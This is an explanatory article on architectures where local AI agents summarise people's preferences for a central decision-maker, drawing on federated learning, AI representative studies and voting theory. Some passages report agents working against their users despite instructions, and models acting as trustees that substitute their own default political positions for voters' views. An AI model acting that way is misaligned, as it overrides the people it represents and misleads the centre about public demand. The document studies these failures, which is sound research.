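# Federated and hierarchical architectures in which local agents summarise individual preferences for a central decision-maker

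## What is this architecture, and why would anyone build it?

A federated architecture for collective decisions lets one computer system act on behalf of many people without collecting their personal data. Each person has a local agent, software that learns what that person wants. The local agent sends a summary to the centre, the system that chooses actions affecting everybody. A summary is whatever the agent sends in place of the raw data. In larger versions, an aggregator combines the summaries from a district or a hospital and sends the result to the centre.

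The architecture combines ideas from machine learning, economics, voting theory and privacy research. Some of its parts run on millions of phones, while others exist only as laboratory studies or proposals. The complete design has no founding text and no known deployment.

### One cycle, with a bus timetable

Suppose a city lets such a centre set its bus timetable, and riders who agree to take part run a local agent on their phones. Each cycle has five steps.

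1. The centre publishes a timetable.
2. The timetable changes people's days. A nurse coming off a night shift waits longer in the cold; a student across town gets a direct ride to college.
3. Each local agent records whatever signs of this its phone can pick up, such as a missed connection, a taxi receipt or a complaint in a message to a friend. From these it infers what its person thinks of the timetable and what that person would have liked better.
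4. The agent sends a summary to the centre, or to a district aggregator that merges it with the neighbours' summaries. The receipt and the message stay on the phone.
5. The centre combines the summaries, works out a better timetable and publishes it, and the cycle starts again.

The centre has to use this loop to learn how its choices affect people. It never observes those people directly and only receives reports afterwards from the riders who joined.

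A preference is a comparison, such as the nurse preferring an early bus to a frequent one. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, which lets the centre weigh a large loss for the nurse against a small gain for the student. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell credits the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 redefined value as a quantity inside the person instead of something outside, usually money. Nobody can measure that quantity directly, so software has to estimate it. A common tool is the reward model, which learns from people's choices to score how much they would like an output. If the nurse chooses between pairs of timetables, a reward model trained on her choices can score a timetable she has never seen, although the score is an estimate of her utility and can be wrong.

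Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, come closest to writing the setting down in symbols. In a simpler notation than theirs, let $u_i(x)$ be the payoff, or utility, that person $i$ gets from outcome $x$. With $n$ people, a utilitarian decision process is one that makes the average payoff $W(x)$ as high as it can be in expectation:

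$$W(x) = \frac{u_1(x) + u_2(x) + \dots + u_n(x)}{n}$$

In the bus case, $x$ is a timetable. The centre aims to maximise $W$ but sees only summaries of the $u_i$. Whether $W$ is the right target is also disputed, because an average can rise while the nurse's mornings get steadily worse. Russell proposes that machines learn a person's objectives from that person's behaviour, and he lists how a machine should decide for more than one human as an open problem.

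### Federated learning and federated analytics

Engineers have made most progress on the communication between devices and the centre. Federated learning began at Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues named it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models on what people type and photograph without uploading that data. McMahan and Ramage explained the method to the public in *Federated Learning* (2017). A phone downloads the current model, improves it using the data on the phone, and sends back only a small update describing the changes. The server averages that update with many others, and the process repeats. Google first tested the method in Gboard, its Android keyboard, where each phone trained the model on whether its user had clicked on a suggested search.

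Google, Apple and Meta have since built production systems for federated learning. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google has trained and launched more than thirty Gboard language models this way, with a formal privacy guarantee.

Federated analytics uses the same infrastructure as federated learning but does not train a model. *Federated Analytics* (Ramage and Mazzocchi, 2020) introduced it as a way to compute ordinary statistics, such as counts and rates, over data that stay on people's devices. One of its examples closely resembles the bus cycle on a smaller scale. Pixel phones have a feature called Now Playing that names the song playing in the room, using a database of songs stored on the phone. Google sends the same database to every phone in a region, so it needs to know which songs to include. Several hundred phones at a time compute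 how often they have recognised each song and send the encrypted rates to a server, which can decrypt only the total. Engineers then revise the database. The first revision raised song recognition by 5% across all Pixel phones.

Now Playing shows that a centre can use summaries to improve its decisions without seeing anyone's listening history. But it is an easy case. Phones only had to record which songs they recognised, not infer what their owners wanted. Hardly anyone loses when the song database improves, whereas moving a bus helps one rider and hurts another.

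The definition of the technique has also changed. In 2019, Google researchers proposed a definition that required each device to store its raw data locally and never transfer them. Daly and colleagues suggest a looser one, under which people control which computations may use their data, wherever the data are stored. Newer systems already meet only the looser definition. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted words that are missing from their dictionaries, and only code that the phone has approved in advance can decrypt them. Google used it to find 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that by May 2026 federated analytics was in use in Gboard and Google's Pixel Recorder app, and describes a plan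 to extend it to Android's on-device safety features.

Neither technique gives anybody a representative. Work on that half of the design is newer and there is less of it. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, present a platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives the motive, which is that no human representative can attend every conversation that matters. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes models that vote on behalf of small investors, eventually as those investors would vote if they had more time and knowledge. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, has sketched nearly the whole cycle in a thought experiment about a state that considers phasing out petrol vehicles. Each citizen's agent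 receives a forecast of how the law would affect that household's finances and local air, and legislators see a detailed map of who would accept the change and on what conditions.

### What travels upward, and by what route

In the bus case, the simplest summary is a number, such as how satisfied the rider was or how many connections failed. Numbers are easy to add up, but the total doesn't show how each rider fared. A ranking of candidate timetables avoids the question of whether one rider's seven means the same as another's, but it leaves out how strongly each rider feels, so the nurse and a mildly inconvenienced shopper can send identical rankings.

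A model update is a list of adjustments to the numbers inside a shared model, such as one that predicts how riders will react to a timetable. It can hold a lot of information, but an official couldn't learn what the nurse wants by reading it. A text summary can include her reasons. In the consensus-finding experiments that Jarrett and colleagues draw on, groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom wrote opinions on a political question, a language model drafted a joint statement, the participants critiqued the draft, and the model revised it. Jarrett and colleagues then trained other language models to write the opinions and critiques in the participants' place. Text is the hardest kind of summary to combine by a fixed rule, and a sentence that gives a reason often identifies its writer.

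Local agents can report directly to the centre (a flat arrangement) or through aggregators that combine their reports on the way (a layered one). Layers are normal in large systems. *Totoro+* (2026) lists frameworks at Meta, LinkedIn, Google, IBM and Apple that use a centralised or hierarchical arrangement with one master and many workers. In Google's design, described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), a master aggregator starts further aggregators beneath it, depending on how many devices take part and how large their updates are.

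In most such systems, the middle layer is there to cut traffic to the centre and reduce delay. *Federated Forensics* (Withanage, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also enforce legal limits on where data is used. The paper considers police forces that train a model together, although the law forbids some of their material from influencing a model used abroad. A flat system produces one shared model, so it must leave the restricted material out, even for the force that could lawfully use it at home. An aggregator at the border can use the restricted updates locally without forwarding them. In a prototype that sorted malware into families, accuracy on the restricted families was 0% with the lawful flat system and 93.0% with the aggregator, 4.4 points lower than when the restriction was ignored. A district aggregator in the bus city could similarly use reports about a school run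 to adjust the local service without passing them on.

### Reasons to leave the data where they are

Privacy is the reason engineers give most often. A rider's movements and messages reveal far more than the city needs for a timetable, and storing them centrally exposes them to theft and later misuse. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never hold more information than the data behind it and usually holds much less. But they also note that for some simple language models, a single phone's update reveals exactly which words its owner typed. Working systems therefore add secure aggregation, which shows the server only the total of many users' updates, and differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can alter the result.

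McMahan and colleagues' second reason is the volume of data. Phones hold more data than their owners' connections can conveniently upload, and a model update is often small by comparison. How much this matters depends on what the local agent reads. A year of one rider's journeys fits in a small file, so a city could easily collect these files. But if the agent draws on photographs, sound and correspondence, uploading everything becomes a serious burden.

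The remaining reason comes from the economist Hayek (1945), who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. Much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which ship is sailing half empty, and only the people on the spot have it. The nurse knows that her ward hands over late on Fridays. No transport database records that, but an agent that has observed her Friday routine might infer it.

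Hayek would have objected to the rest of the design. He held that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because statistics lump together things whose differences may determine the right decision, and he concluded that decisions should be left to the person on the spot. He did admire one kind of summary, prices, because when tin becomes scarce a higher price leads its users to economise even if they don't know the reason for the scarcity. But prices reach people who already know the local details, whereas this architecture sends summaries from those people to a centre that lacks them. The best reply is that some decisions can't be left to the person on the spot because one action has to serve everyone. Riders can't each have their own timetable, for example. Somebody then has to combine what people know, and Hayek's objection becomes a warning about how much knowledge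 will be lost in the process.

### What pooling the data would do better

The obvious alternative is to collect all the data and analyse it centrally. For plain prediction, models trained without pooling the data seem to perform nearly as well. *A comprehensive experimental comparison between federated and centralized learning* (Garst, Dekker and Reinders, 2025) tested several kinds of model on five datasets, from handwritten digits to heart scans, and found that the two approaches performed similarly under a wide range of conditions. *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality* (Tahir, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies that predicted patients' deaths. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, federated models scored 0.81 and pooled ones 0.82, though four of the nine studies had a high risk of bias. In one of the nine studies, federated training took about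 nine times as long.

The gap can be wider when the sites' data differ. *Federated Learning Based on Fuzzy Fusion Rules* tested fault detection in a chemical plant with unevenly spread data. A pooled model reached 98.5% accuracy, and a federated method designed to handle the unevenness reached 95.5%. All of these tests also have right answers that are the same for everyone, such as whether a digit is a four or a nine. They provide little evidence about cases where people want different things, such as riders who want opposite things from the same bus.

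Pooling probably has bigger advantages than accuracy. An analyst with the raw data can ask a question that nobody thought of beforehand, whereas in the Gboard system, devices approve particular analyses when they upload, so a new question needs a new collection. Mistakes are also easier to find in raw data. Garst and colleagues warn that both approaches suffer when sites measure things differently, but that the problem can more easily go unnoticed when the data are kept apart. If phones in one district logged waiting times wrongly, an analyst might spot the error at a glance in a pooled dataset. Federation also limits model size. Daly and colleagues report that practical federated systems reliably train only models with millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while large language models have billions.

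A city whose riders trusted it completely would do better to pool their data when planning a bus timetable. The case for the federated design depends on riders not fully trusting the city, or on the local agent using information that no rider would hand over.

### Where it can fail

The cycle can go wrong at four points, and a problem at any one of them is enough to give the city a bad timetable.

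The local agent can misread its person. Jarrett and colleagues sensibly judge a representative by whether the decision process gives people the same expected payoffs as if the person had taken part, even if the representative uses different words. That standard can be hard to meet. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had 12 people help build agents that expressed their preferences about household energy. Most came to feel well represented, but a separate check found mixed agreement between people and agents, and the agents' answers were more alike than the people's. An agent that understands its user can also serve them badly. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) reports that personal agents can work against their users' interests even when instructed to put those interests first.

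Even if a local agent reads someone's preferences perfectly, its summary can leave out the part that mattered. In Now Playing, phones can count only songs that are already in the database, so a popular song that is missing from it never shows up in the tally. Similarly, a count of bus passengers leaves out people who stay at home because no bus comes.

Accurate summaries can mislead when combined, even if the centre combines them without error. Suppose half a district wants the last bus early in the evening, to meet a train, and half wants it after the pubs close. The average request is for a bus in between, which misses the train and leaves before the pubs close.

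People may also misreport their preferences. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models two friends who each decide how much to reveal to an AI representative before the system averages the representatives' outputs into one plan for the weekend. The AI starts from a general picture of what people like, so a friend who reveals little gets a representative that reflects a typical person's preferences. Each friend's choice also changes what the other ends up with, so deciding how much to reveal is strategic. A cruder strategy is to exaggerate. If the centre takes an average, a rider who wants the bus slightly earlier can move the timetable further her way by asking for it much earlier.

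## Can a local agent faithfully report what its person wants?

Suppose the nurse's agent reports that she wants the first bus to leave at six. Someone could check the report by comparing it with what she would have said herself, by asking her whether she approves of it, or by asking whether the city ends up with the timetable it would have chosen if she had spoken for herself. An agent can pass one of these checks and fail the others. A harder problem is that the nurse may want something bad for her, and people disagree about whether a good agent should then pass her wish on.

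### Matching outcomes instead of words

Jarrett and colleagues defend the check on outcomes. They first consider the most obvious alternative, requiring the agent to be a digital clone that would say everything its person would say, with the same probability, in every situation. They find this test of representation both too strict and too weak.

Requiring the agent to be a clone, writing exactly what its person would write, is too strict because much of what people say has no bearing on the decision. If a nurse would write "six sharp, please" and her agent writes "06:00", the centre sets the same timetable, but the agent has failed as a clone. It would be enough for the agent to copy the part of her message that matters to the decision, but nobody knows how to separate that part from the rest.

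A perfect clone of a person would pass any test, but trained models are never perfect, and a small difference between agent and person can grow over several rounds. Suppose the agent sounds just like the nurse except that it fails to object to one line of a draft timetable. The next draft builds on that line, other riders respond to it, and the final timetable may be far from the one she would have got by responding herself.

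Jarrett and colleagues therefore consider two looser tests. An agent passes the step-by-step test if replacing the person with the agent leaves the value of every step in the process unchanged, for every way of valuing where that step might lead. The outcome test requires only that everyone's expected payoff at the end stays the same. Every clone passes the step-by-step test, and every agent that passes it also passes the outcome test, but the reverse doesn't hold. They prove this with an agent that copies the content of its person's messages but always writes in one fixed style. If style affects nobody's payoff, the agent passes the outcome test even though it isn't a clone.

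To measure how far agents fall short, let $u(x)$ be the list of everyone's payoffs from outcome $x$, and let $m$ be a decision process, such as the centre's procedure for turning summaries into a timetable. In slightly simplified notation, the shortfall is

$$D = \max_{m,\,u}\; L\big(\mathbb{E}[u(x)\mid \text{people take part in } m],\; \mathbb{E}[u(x)\mid \text{agents take part in } m]\big)$$

where $L$ measures how far apart the two lists are. A perfect set of agents has $D = 0$. The maximum means that agents have to do well under the least favourable process and payoffs among those considered.

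That maximum is important but easy to overlook. If the centre ignored the nurse completely, she would get the same timetable whatever her agent reported, so an agent that sent gibberish would pass a test that used only that centre. Outcomes are good evidence of faithfulness only when the process responds to what people say.

### Agents that write critiques

Jarrett and colleagues' own experiment partly had this problem. They used records of 1,662 of the British consensus-finding sessions, which had 2,290 participants. They trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 1,332 of the sessions and tested them on the other 330, which involved different people and questions.

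The models replaced people only at the critique stage. Each received the question, the person's own opinion, the draft statement, and what the same person had written about other questions. Those earlier writings helped a great deal, while a demographic profile alone did much worse and adding one to the writings made almost no difference. The models were trained to give a high probability to the critique the person actually wrote, which is the cloning objective that Jarrett and colleagues reject as a test but still find convenient for training.

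One participant supported a tax on large fortunes but worried that a severe tax would drive the wealthy abroad. The small trained model's response expressed only agreement with the draft, while the large one's also included the concern about people leaving.

The researchers then gave the models' critiques to the system that revises the statement, and compared the results with statements revised from the human critiques. Untrained models significantly lowered the estimated payoffs. Trained models lowered them little or not at all, whether they replaced one participant or the whole group. But when another language model compared the revised statements, replacing one person made only a modest difference even with the worst model, apparently because the revising system tends to ignore unusual critiques. Replacing everyone was a more demanding test, and the large trained model did notably better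 on it than the others.

This is encouraging, but the agents worked from opinions that people had already written, and getting those is probably the hardest part of the job to automate. The payoffs also came from a model that predicts agreement, and no participant read a statement the agents had helped to produce.

### Agents that speak while their users are away

Habermolt, the public platform that Low and colleagues built, removes most of that help. Its agents also write the opinions, often without their users knowing which debates the agents have joined. By May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

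An agent first gets to know its user through conversation and keeps a plain text memory of the user's views. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges the memory sufficient. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences, may propose a statement for the whole group to adopt, and ranks all the statements proposed so far. The user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews the user about that topic.

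The platform picks a winner with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by how many agents rank one above the other. When majority preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), the method uses chains of these comparisons to settle the result. The platform places a new statement in the middle of each agent's ranking until the agent next updates it. Users can edit the memory, the opinion or the ranking at any time, and the platform then recomputes the result.

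Low and colleagues asked whether opinions written from memory represent users as well as opinions written after an interview. They had no direct measure, so they measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were to one another. Software converted each text into a list of numbers and compared the lists, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. The 766 opinions written from memory averaged 0.745. Those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, but there were only 33 of them. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is".

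Longer user profiles didn't seem to help. If anything, agents that had them wrote opinions slightly more like everyone else's, with a correlation of 0.15. A wider choice of models didn't seem to help either. Users can connect agents that they run elsewhere, presumably on a variety of models, and the 107 opinions from these agents had an average similarity of 0.747. Low and colleagues suspect that agents express the language model's default view of a topic instead of the user's.

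That is plausible, but similarity is only indirect evidence of misrepresentation. People who join the same platform may really agree with each other. Two opinions can also share their wording but differ on the point that matters, or agree on that point in different words, and an agent could make its opinions more distinctive by inventing things. Low and colleagues argue that differences between the users can't explain the whole gap between memory and interview. That claim seems to need a caveat, since a user who sends an agent to a particular debate has probably thought about the topic more than most. A better test would have the same users answer the same question themselves and compare their answers with their agents'.

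### A statement everyone recognises, or one somebody can use

Representation can also fail after the opinions have been collected. Joint statements that every agent recognises as its own tend to be vague, because naming a responsible body and a deadline gives somebody a reason to object. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten deliberations. Two language models judged, for each agent, whether a method's statement fitted that agent's profile and opinion better than a statement written by a single model in one go. They also scored how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for something resembling a drafted law.

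| Method | Preferred to the baseline (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own system | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, counted by another rule | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model, standard instructions (the baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |

Habermolt's system produced the most representative statements, and a single model instructed to be specific produced the most actionable ones. Changing the counting rule made little difference. Methods that separated writing the statements from ranking them did worse than letting agents do both, although Low and colleagues had worried that combining the two would distort the result.

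The size of the trade-off depends on the judge. Specific statements did much worse than Habermolt's own on representativeness according to the GPT judge, but almost as well according to the Claude judge, which also rated them about twice as actionable. If the Claude judge is right, specific statements would be the better choice for most purposes. The test covered ten deliberations and used no human judges, so it is hard to say which judge is right.

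### Whether people notice

Users are the obvious people to notice when an agent misrepresents them, and Habermolt makes this easy by emailing each user every week about the agent's recent action that is most likely to do so. Yet of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions or may not have checked them.

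The few corrections that Low and colleagues could examine mostly concerned tone and balance. Users softened claims, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. They also added considerations that the agent had left out, and one user asked for simpler language because the opinion made no sense to them. A correction usually updates the agent's memory but doesn't change earlier opinions on similar topics, so an agent that has written many opinions can leave the same mistake in many of them.

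People who do check their agent may still approve of it when it gets them wrong. In Fell's energy study, 10 of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, but they had just spent an hour correcting it on a few test questions. On new questions, the agents always chose a side, while people sometimes chose neither. One question proposed slowing the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person against. The interviews hadn't covered cars, so the agents relied on general values, while the people thought about needing the car in a hurry.

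The agents did best on questions where participants agreed with one another, and a generic answer would have done just as well on those. Participants could not see this because each saw only their own agent. Some also moved towards their agent's answer after reading it, so part of the agreement between participants and their agents came from the participants changing. Fell calls this combination an "overtrust engine". Twelve people are too few to show how common it is, and people's answers to unfamiliar questions vary from day to day anyway. But it is a good reason not to treat a person's approval of their agent as proof that the agent is accurate.

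The largest test with real people is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), in which 746 Americans helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. Participants joined a discussion with four AI agents themselves, let an agent interview them and speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. They rated these 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 respectively on a ten-point scale. Being represented by an agent closed a little over half of the gap between the single system and taking part in person on that scale, 68% of it on a longer satisfaction questionnaire, and 82% on perceived fairness.

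Participants generally thought that their agents had represented them accurately. Surprisingly, their views on accuracy explained almost none of their remaining preference for speaking for themselves. Some complained about a loss of control, and one felt that the others had "steamrolled" the agent. People seem to value taking part for its own sake, which a more accurate agent wouldn't provide.

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents for simulated people, and found that an agent pulled the final budget closer to its person's wishes if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents on the other four models, and those on Mistral Large had less. By the outcome test, these differences in influence are a failure of representation even if every agent describes its person perfectly. Two riders who want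 the same bus should have the same effect on the timetable, but the one with the more persuasive agent will have more.

### Training a summary to predict choices

Habermolt's agents decide for themselves what to write in their memories. An alternative is to train agents to record whatever helps predict a person's choices. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called PLUS in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

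A standard reward model gives every option a single score, $r$, and predicts that a person will choose option $A$ over option $B$ with probability $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$. The function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the nurse prefers $A$ and the student prefers $B$, no single set of scores can be right about both. PLUS lets the scores depend on a short text summary of the person, $z$:

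$$P(A \text{ over } B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A \mid z) - r(B \mid z)\big)$$

One language model, the summariser, reads a person's past conversations and writes a summary, $z$. The reward model uses $z$ to predict which of two responses the person chose. The summariser's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. If the summary omits the decisive fact, the prediction gets worse and the reward falls. The reward model then trains on the improved summaries, and the two models continue to train in turn. Nobody has to specify in advance what a good summary contains. An earlier method, *RLPF* (2024), also rewarded summaries for their predictive value, but kept the predicting model fixed.

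Nam and colleagues tested PLUS on artificial users, such as a population in which half like to talk about dogs and half about cats, and on PRISM, a collection of real conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and various language models. PLUS predicted choices 11–77% more accurately than a standard reward model. With new users and new topics, it beat the best earlier personalised method by 25%. The summaries also worked with GPT-4o, which had no part in the training. Its responses with a person's summary won 72% of comparisons against its responses without one.

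Training the summariser seems to be necessary. Without it, even GPT-4's summaries often missed what mattered, and summaries tended to record what a person had talked about instead of the kind of answer they liked. When the topic changed, the reward model did better with a summary than with the full history. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) also notes the weakness of only placing a user's past choices in the prompt, and proposes training the reward model further when it is used.

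PLUS is attractive for the bus city because the nurse could read her summary and correct it. But a choice between two chatbot answers is much simpler than a choice between two timetables whose effects she would feel for months. The training also rewards a summary for including anything that predicts her choices, which could include an illness she would never want the city to know about.

### Preferences that nobody stated

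An agent is most useful when it can answer questions that its person has never considered. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. In augmented democracy, each citizen could have a software agent that takes positions on individual policies, so that citizens no longer have to accept a party's whole programme.

The data come from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from a set of 67 that the researchers had taken from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on data from half the volunteers and had them predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education, location and political orientation. The best model was right 76.68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

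A fairer comparison is with a rule that left-wing voters always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65–77% of the time when both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule cannot predict a choice. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

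The predictions also helped estimate what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for only roughly 30% of the variation in the policies' popularity across the full group. Adding predicted choices for more volunteers raised this to about 75%. The gains were even larger when the models could learn from some of a person's own choices and only had to predict the rest.

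However, a model that knows only demographic facts must give the same answer for any two people who share them. It predicts what is typical of people like the nurse, which is useful to a pollster but not enough to represent any one of them well. Jarrett and colleagues' finding that past writings help much more than demographics supports this. Gudiño-Rosero also found that all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than people without degrees. Some models often changed their answer when the two policies appeared in the opposite order. A central decision-maker that relied on such agents would understand some groups better than others, and could not tell this from the summaries.

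### Errors that lean the same way

Individual mistakes might not matter much if they cancelled out. Suppose agent $i$ reports $r_i = w_i + e_i + b$, where $w_i$ is what its person wants, $e_i$ is an error specific to that agent, and $b$ is an error all the agents share. If the individual errors are independent and average zero, they nearly disappear from the mean across a million riders, but the shared error does not shrink. The centre therefore needs to know whether agents tend to be wrong in the same direction.

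*The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that agents lean towards popular options. The researchers took 1,000 Facebook users and asked GPT-4o to choose between two pages that the user already followed, so neither answer was wrong. Over 50 choices per user, the model tended to pick the more popular pages. The effect was small, at 0.21 standard deviations for a generic agent and 0.08 for a personalised one, which was given the user's age, gender, ten other pages and a profile based on their posts.

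However, the personalised agent chose from a narrower range of topics than the generic one, apparently because it kept returning to whatever seemed most typical of the user. For a football fan who also likes opera, for example, it would tend to choose football.

In a second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150, and agents made the same number of choices for them. The generic agent's choices were again far less distinctive than the person's own. But the personalised agent's choices were more distinctive than the person's, the opposite of the Facebook result. It again chose a narrower range than the generic agent. Together, the results suggest that agents without much personal information favour popular options for everyone. They also suggest that personal information weakens this bias, sometimes too much, and tends to reduce a person to their most obvious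 traits.

In the bus city, an agent that classes the nurse as a night worker might report her need for an early bus every week but never mention that she visits her mother on Sundays. If other agents make similar omissions, their reports to the centre will show clear demand for commuter services and hardly any for Sunday ones.

### Delegates and trustees

So far, this section has judged a local agent's reports by what the person wants. Political theorists have long disagreed about whether a representative should act as a delegate, who does what constituents ask, or as a trustee, who does what seems best for them even if they would object. Edmund Burke made the classic case for trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". James Madison described representative government as delegation to a small number of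 elected citizens, and warned that enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, apply the distinction to language models. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters and then asked four models to vote on their behalf. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off the voter would be under a "yes" and under a "no" in each of six five-year periods, on a scale from 0 to 100. The total for "yes" was

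$$U_{\text{yes}}(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^{t}\, u_{\text{yes},t}$$

and the trustee voted "yes" if this exceeded the total for "no". With $\alpha$ close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. With a small $\alpha$, the first few years dominate. A second version simply weighed one short-term estimate against one long-term estimate.

On five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, trustees that gave weight to the long term mostly moved towards the experts. Support for restricting emissions rose from 75% among delegates to nearly 100% among these trustees. On contested topics, they moved towards the model's default position, which is the one it took when it had no voter to represent. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. GPT-4o's votes matched its default position 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee.

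The shift was larger for Republican profiles than for Democratic ones. On contested topics, votes cast for Republican profiles agreed with the model's default 19% of the time under delegation and 62% under trusteeship. For Democratic profiles, agreement fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. The change was also larger for low-income voters than for high-income voters.

Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed decisions where experts agree and more biased ones where they don't. The experiment can't quite establish the benefit, because the models' default position matched the experts' on every topic with an expert consensus. A trustee that reasoned carefully about a voter's future would therefore have produced the same votes as one that substituted the model's opinion. Telling them apart would require cases where the model's default is wrong and careful reasoning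 about the person would correct it. The voters were also invented, so nobody could check whether the delegates had predicted their views correctly or whether the voters would have welcomed a trustee.

A person may have no settled preference for an agent to report. In Anthis and colleagues' study, people changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after joining a discussion and 13.9 points after an agent spoke for them. An agent that reports the nurse's first reaction to a new timetable may report a view she would abandon after ten minutes' thought. The proposal to have models vote as small investors would if they had more time and knowledge tries to take this into account. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested something similar in 2004 under the name "extrapolated volition". But in practice the language model would have to decide what the nurse would think after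 reflection.

The case for delegates seems stronger in an architecture that combines many reports. A trustee that misjudges what is good for its person harms only that person, but when a million trustees run on the same model, the model's opinions enter the total a million times and look like public demand. An agent that thinks the nurse is mistaken could still tell her so before it reports. It could also send its own assessment separately, labelled so that the centre knows which number came from her.

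## How much is lost when preferences are shortened into summaries?

Suppose every local agent reads its person perfectly. The centre can still choose the wrong timetable, because a summary leaves something out.

For example, two districts might have to choose between two timetables, A and B. In each district, 160 residents value A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, and 140 value A at 0 and B at 1. The larger group hardly minds which timetable runs, while the smaller group can't use A at all. Each agent reports only which timetable its person prefers, so the central decision-maker doesn't learn how much each person cares. Even with honest reports and an accurate count, A wins by 320 votes to 280, although its total utility is 192 and B's is 408.

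Voting theorists measure this loss with distortion, a concept that Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced in 2006. Let $U(x)$ be the total utility of option $x$, and let $f$ be a rule that turns people's reports into a choice. Then

$$\text{distortion}(f) = \max \frac{\text{highest } U(x) \text{ of any option}}{U(\text{the option } f \text{ chooses})}$$

where the maximum runs over every set of utilities that people might have. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best option. In the bus example the ratio is 408/192, or about 2.1, but other utilities would make a majority vote look worse. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, describe an even split in which A's supporters value both options at 0.5 and B's supporters care only about B. If the tie goes to A, the city gets a quarter of the possible utility when it could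 have had three quarters, so the ratio is 3. With two options and utilities that sum to 1 for each person, a majority vote can't do worse than that, because at least half of the people prefer the winner and each of them values it at 0.5 or more.

Since distortion describes the worst case, a typical vote may lose far less.

### What rankings can guarantee

Worst-case distortion grows quickly with the number of options. Suppose there are $m$ timetables and $n$ riders, each rider's utilities sum to 1, and the centre chooses the timetable with the most first places. At least $n/m$ riders put the winner first, and each of them values it at $1/m$ or more, so its total utility is at least $n/m^2$. No timetable can total more than $n$. The distortion is therefore at most $m^2$, which is 256 for 16 timetables.

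Asking for full rankings barely improves this guarantee. Suppose 14 of the 16 timetables are each the favourite of one-fourteenth of riders, and the other two, the runners-up, are each the second choice of half the riders. The centre can't use the rankings to tell the 14 favourites apart, or to tell the two runners-up apart. If it picks one of the 14, that timetable's supporters may turn out to be indifferent among all 16, while half the city values a runner-up at 0.5. If it picks a runner-up, the riders who ranked it second may value it at zero. Either way the loss can be 56-fold, and for large $m$ it grows in proportion to $m^2$. This holds for every deterministic rule, meaning one that always makes the same choice from the same reports.

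Under some respected voting rules, there is no limit to how many times more valuable the best option can be than the winner. The Borda count gives an option points for its place in each ranking, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose half the riders rank four timetables A, C, D, B and the other half rank them B, C, D, A, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places. C wins with an average of 2 points, while A and B average 1.5. If every rider values their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, C is worth 0 to every rider, while A and B are each worth 1 to half of them.

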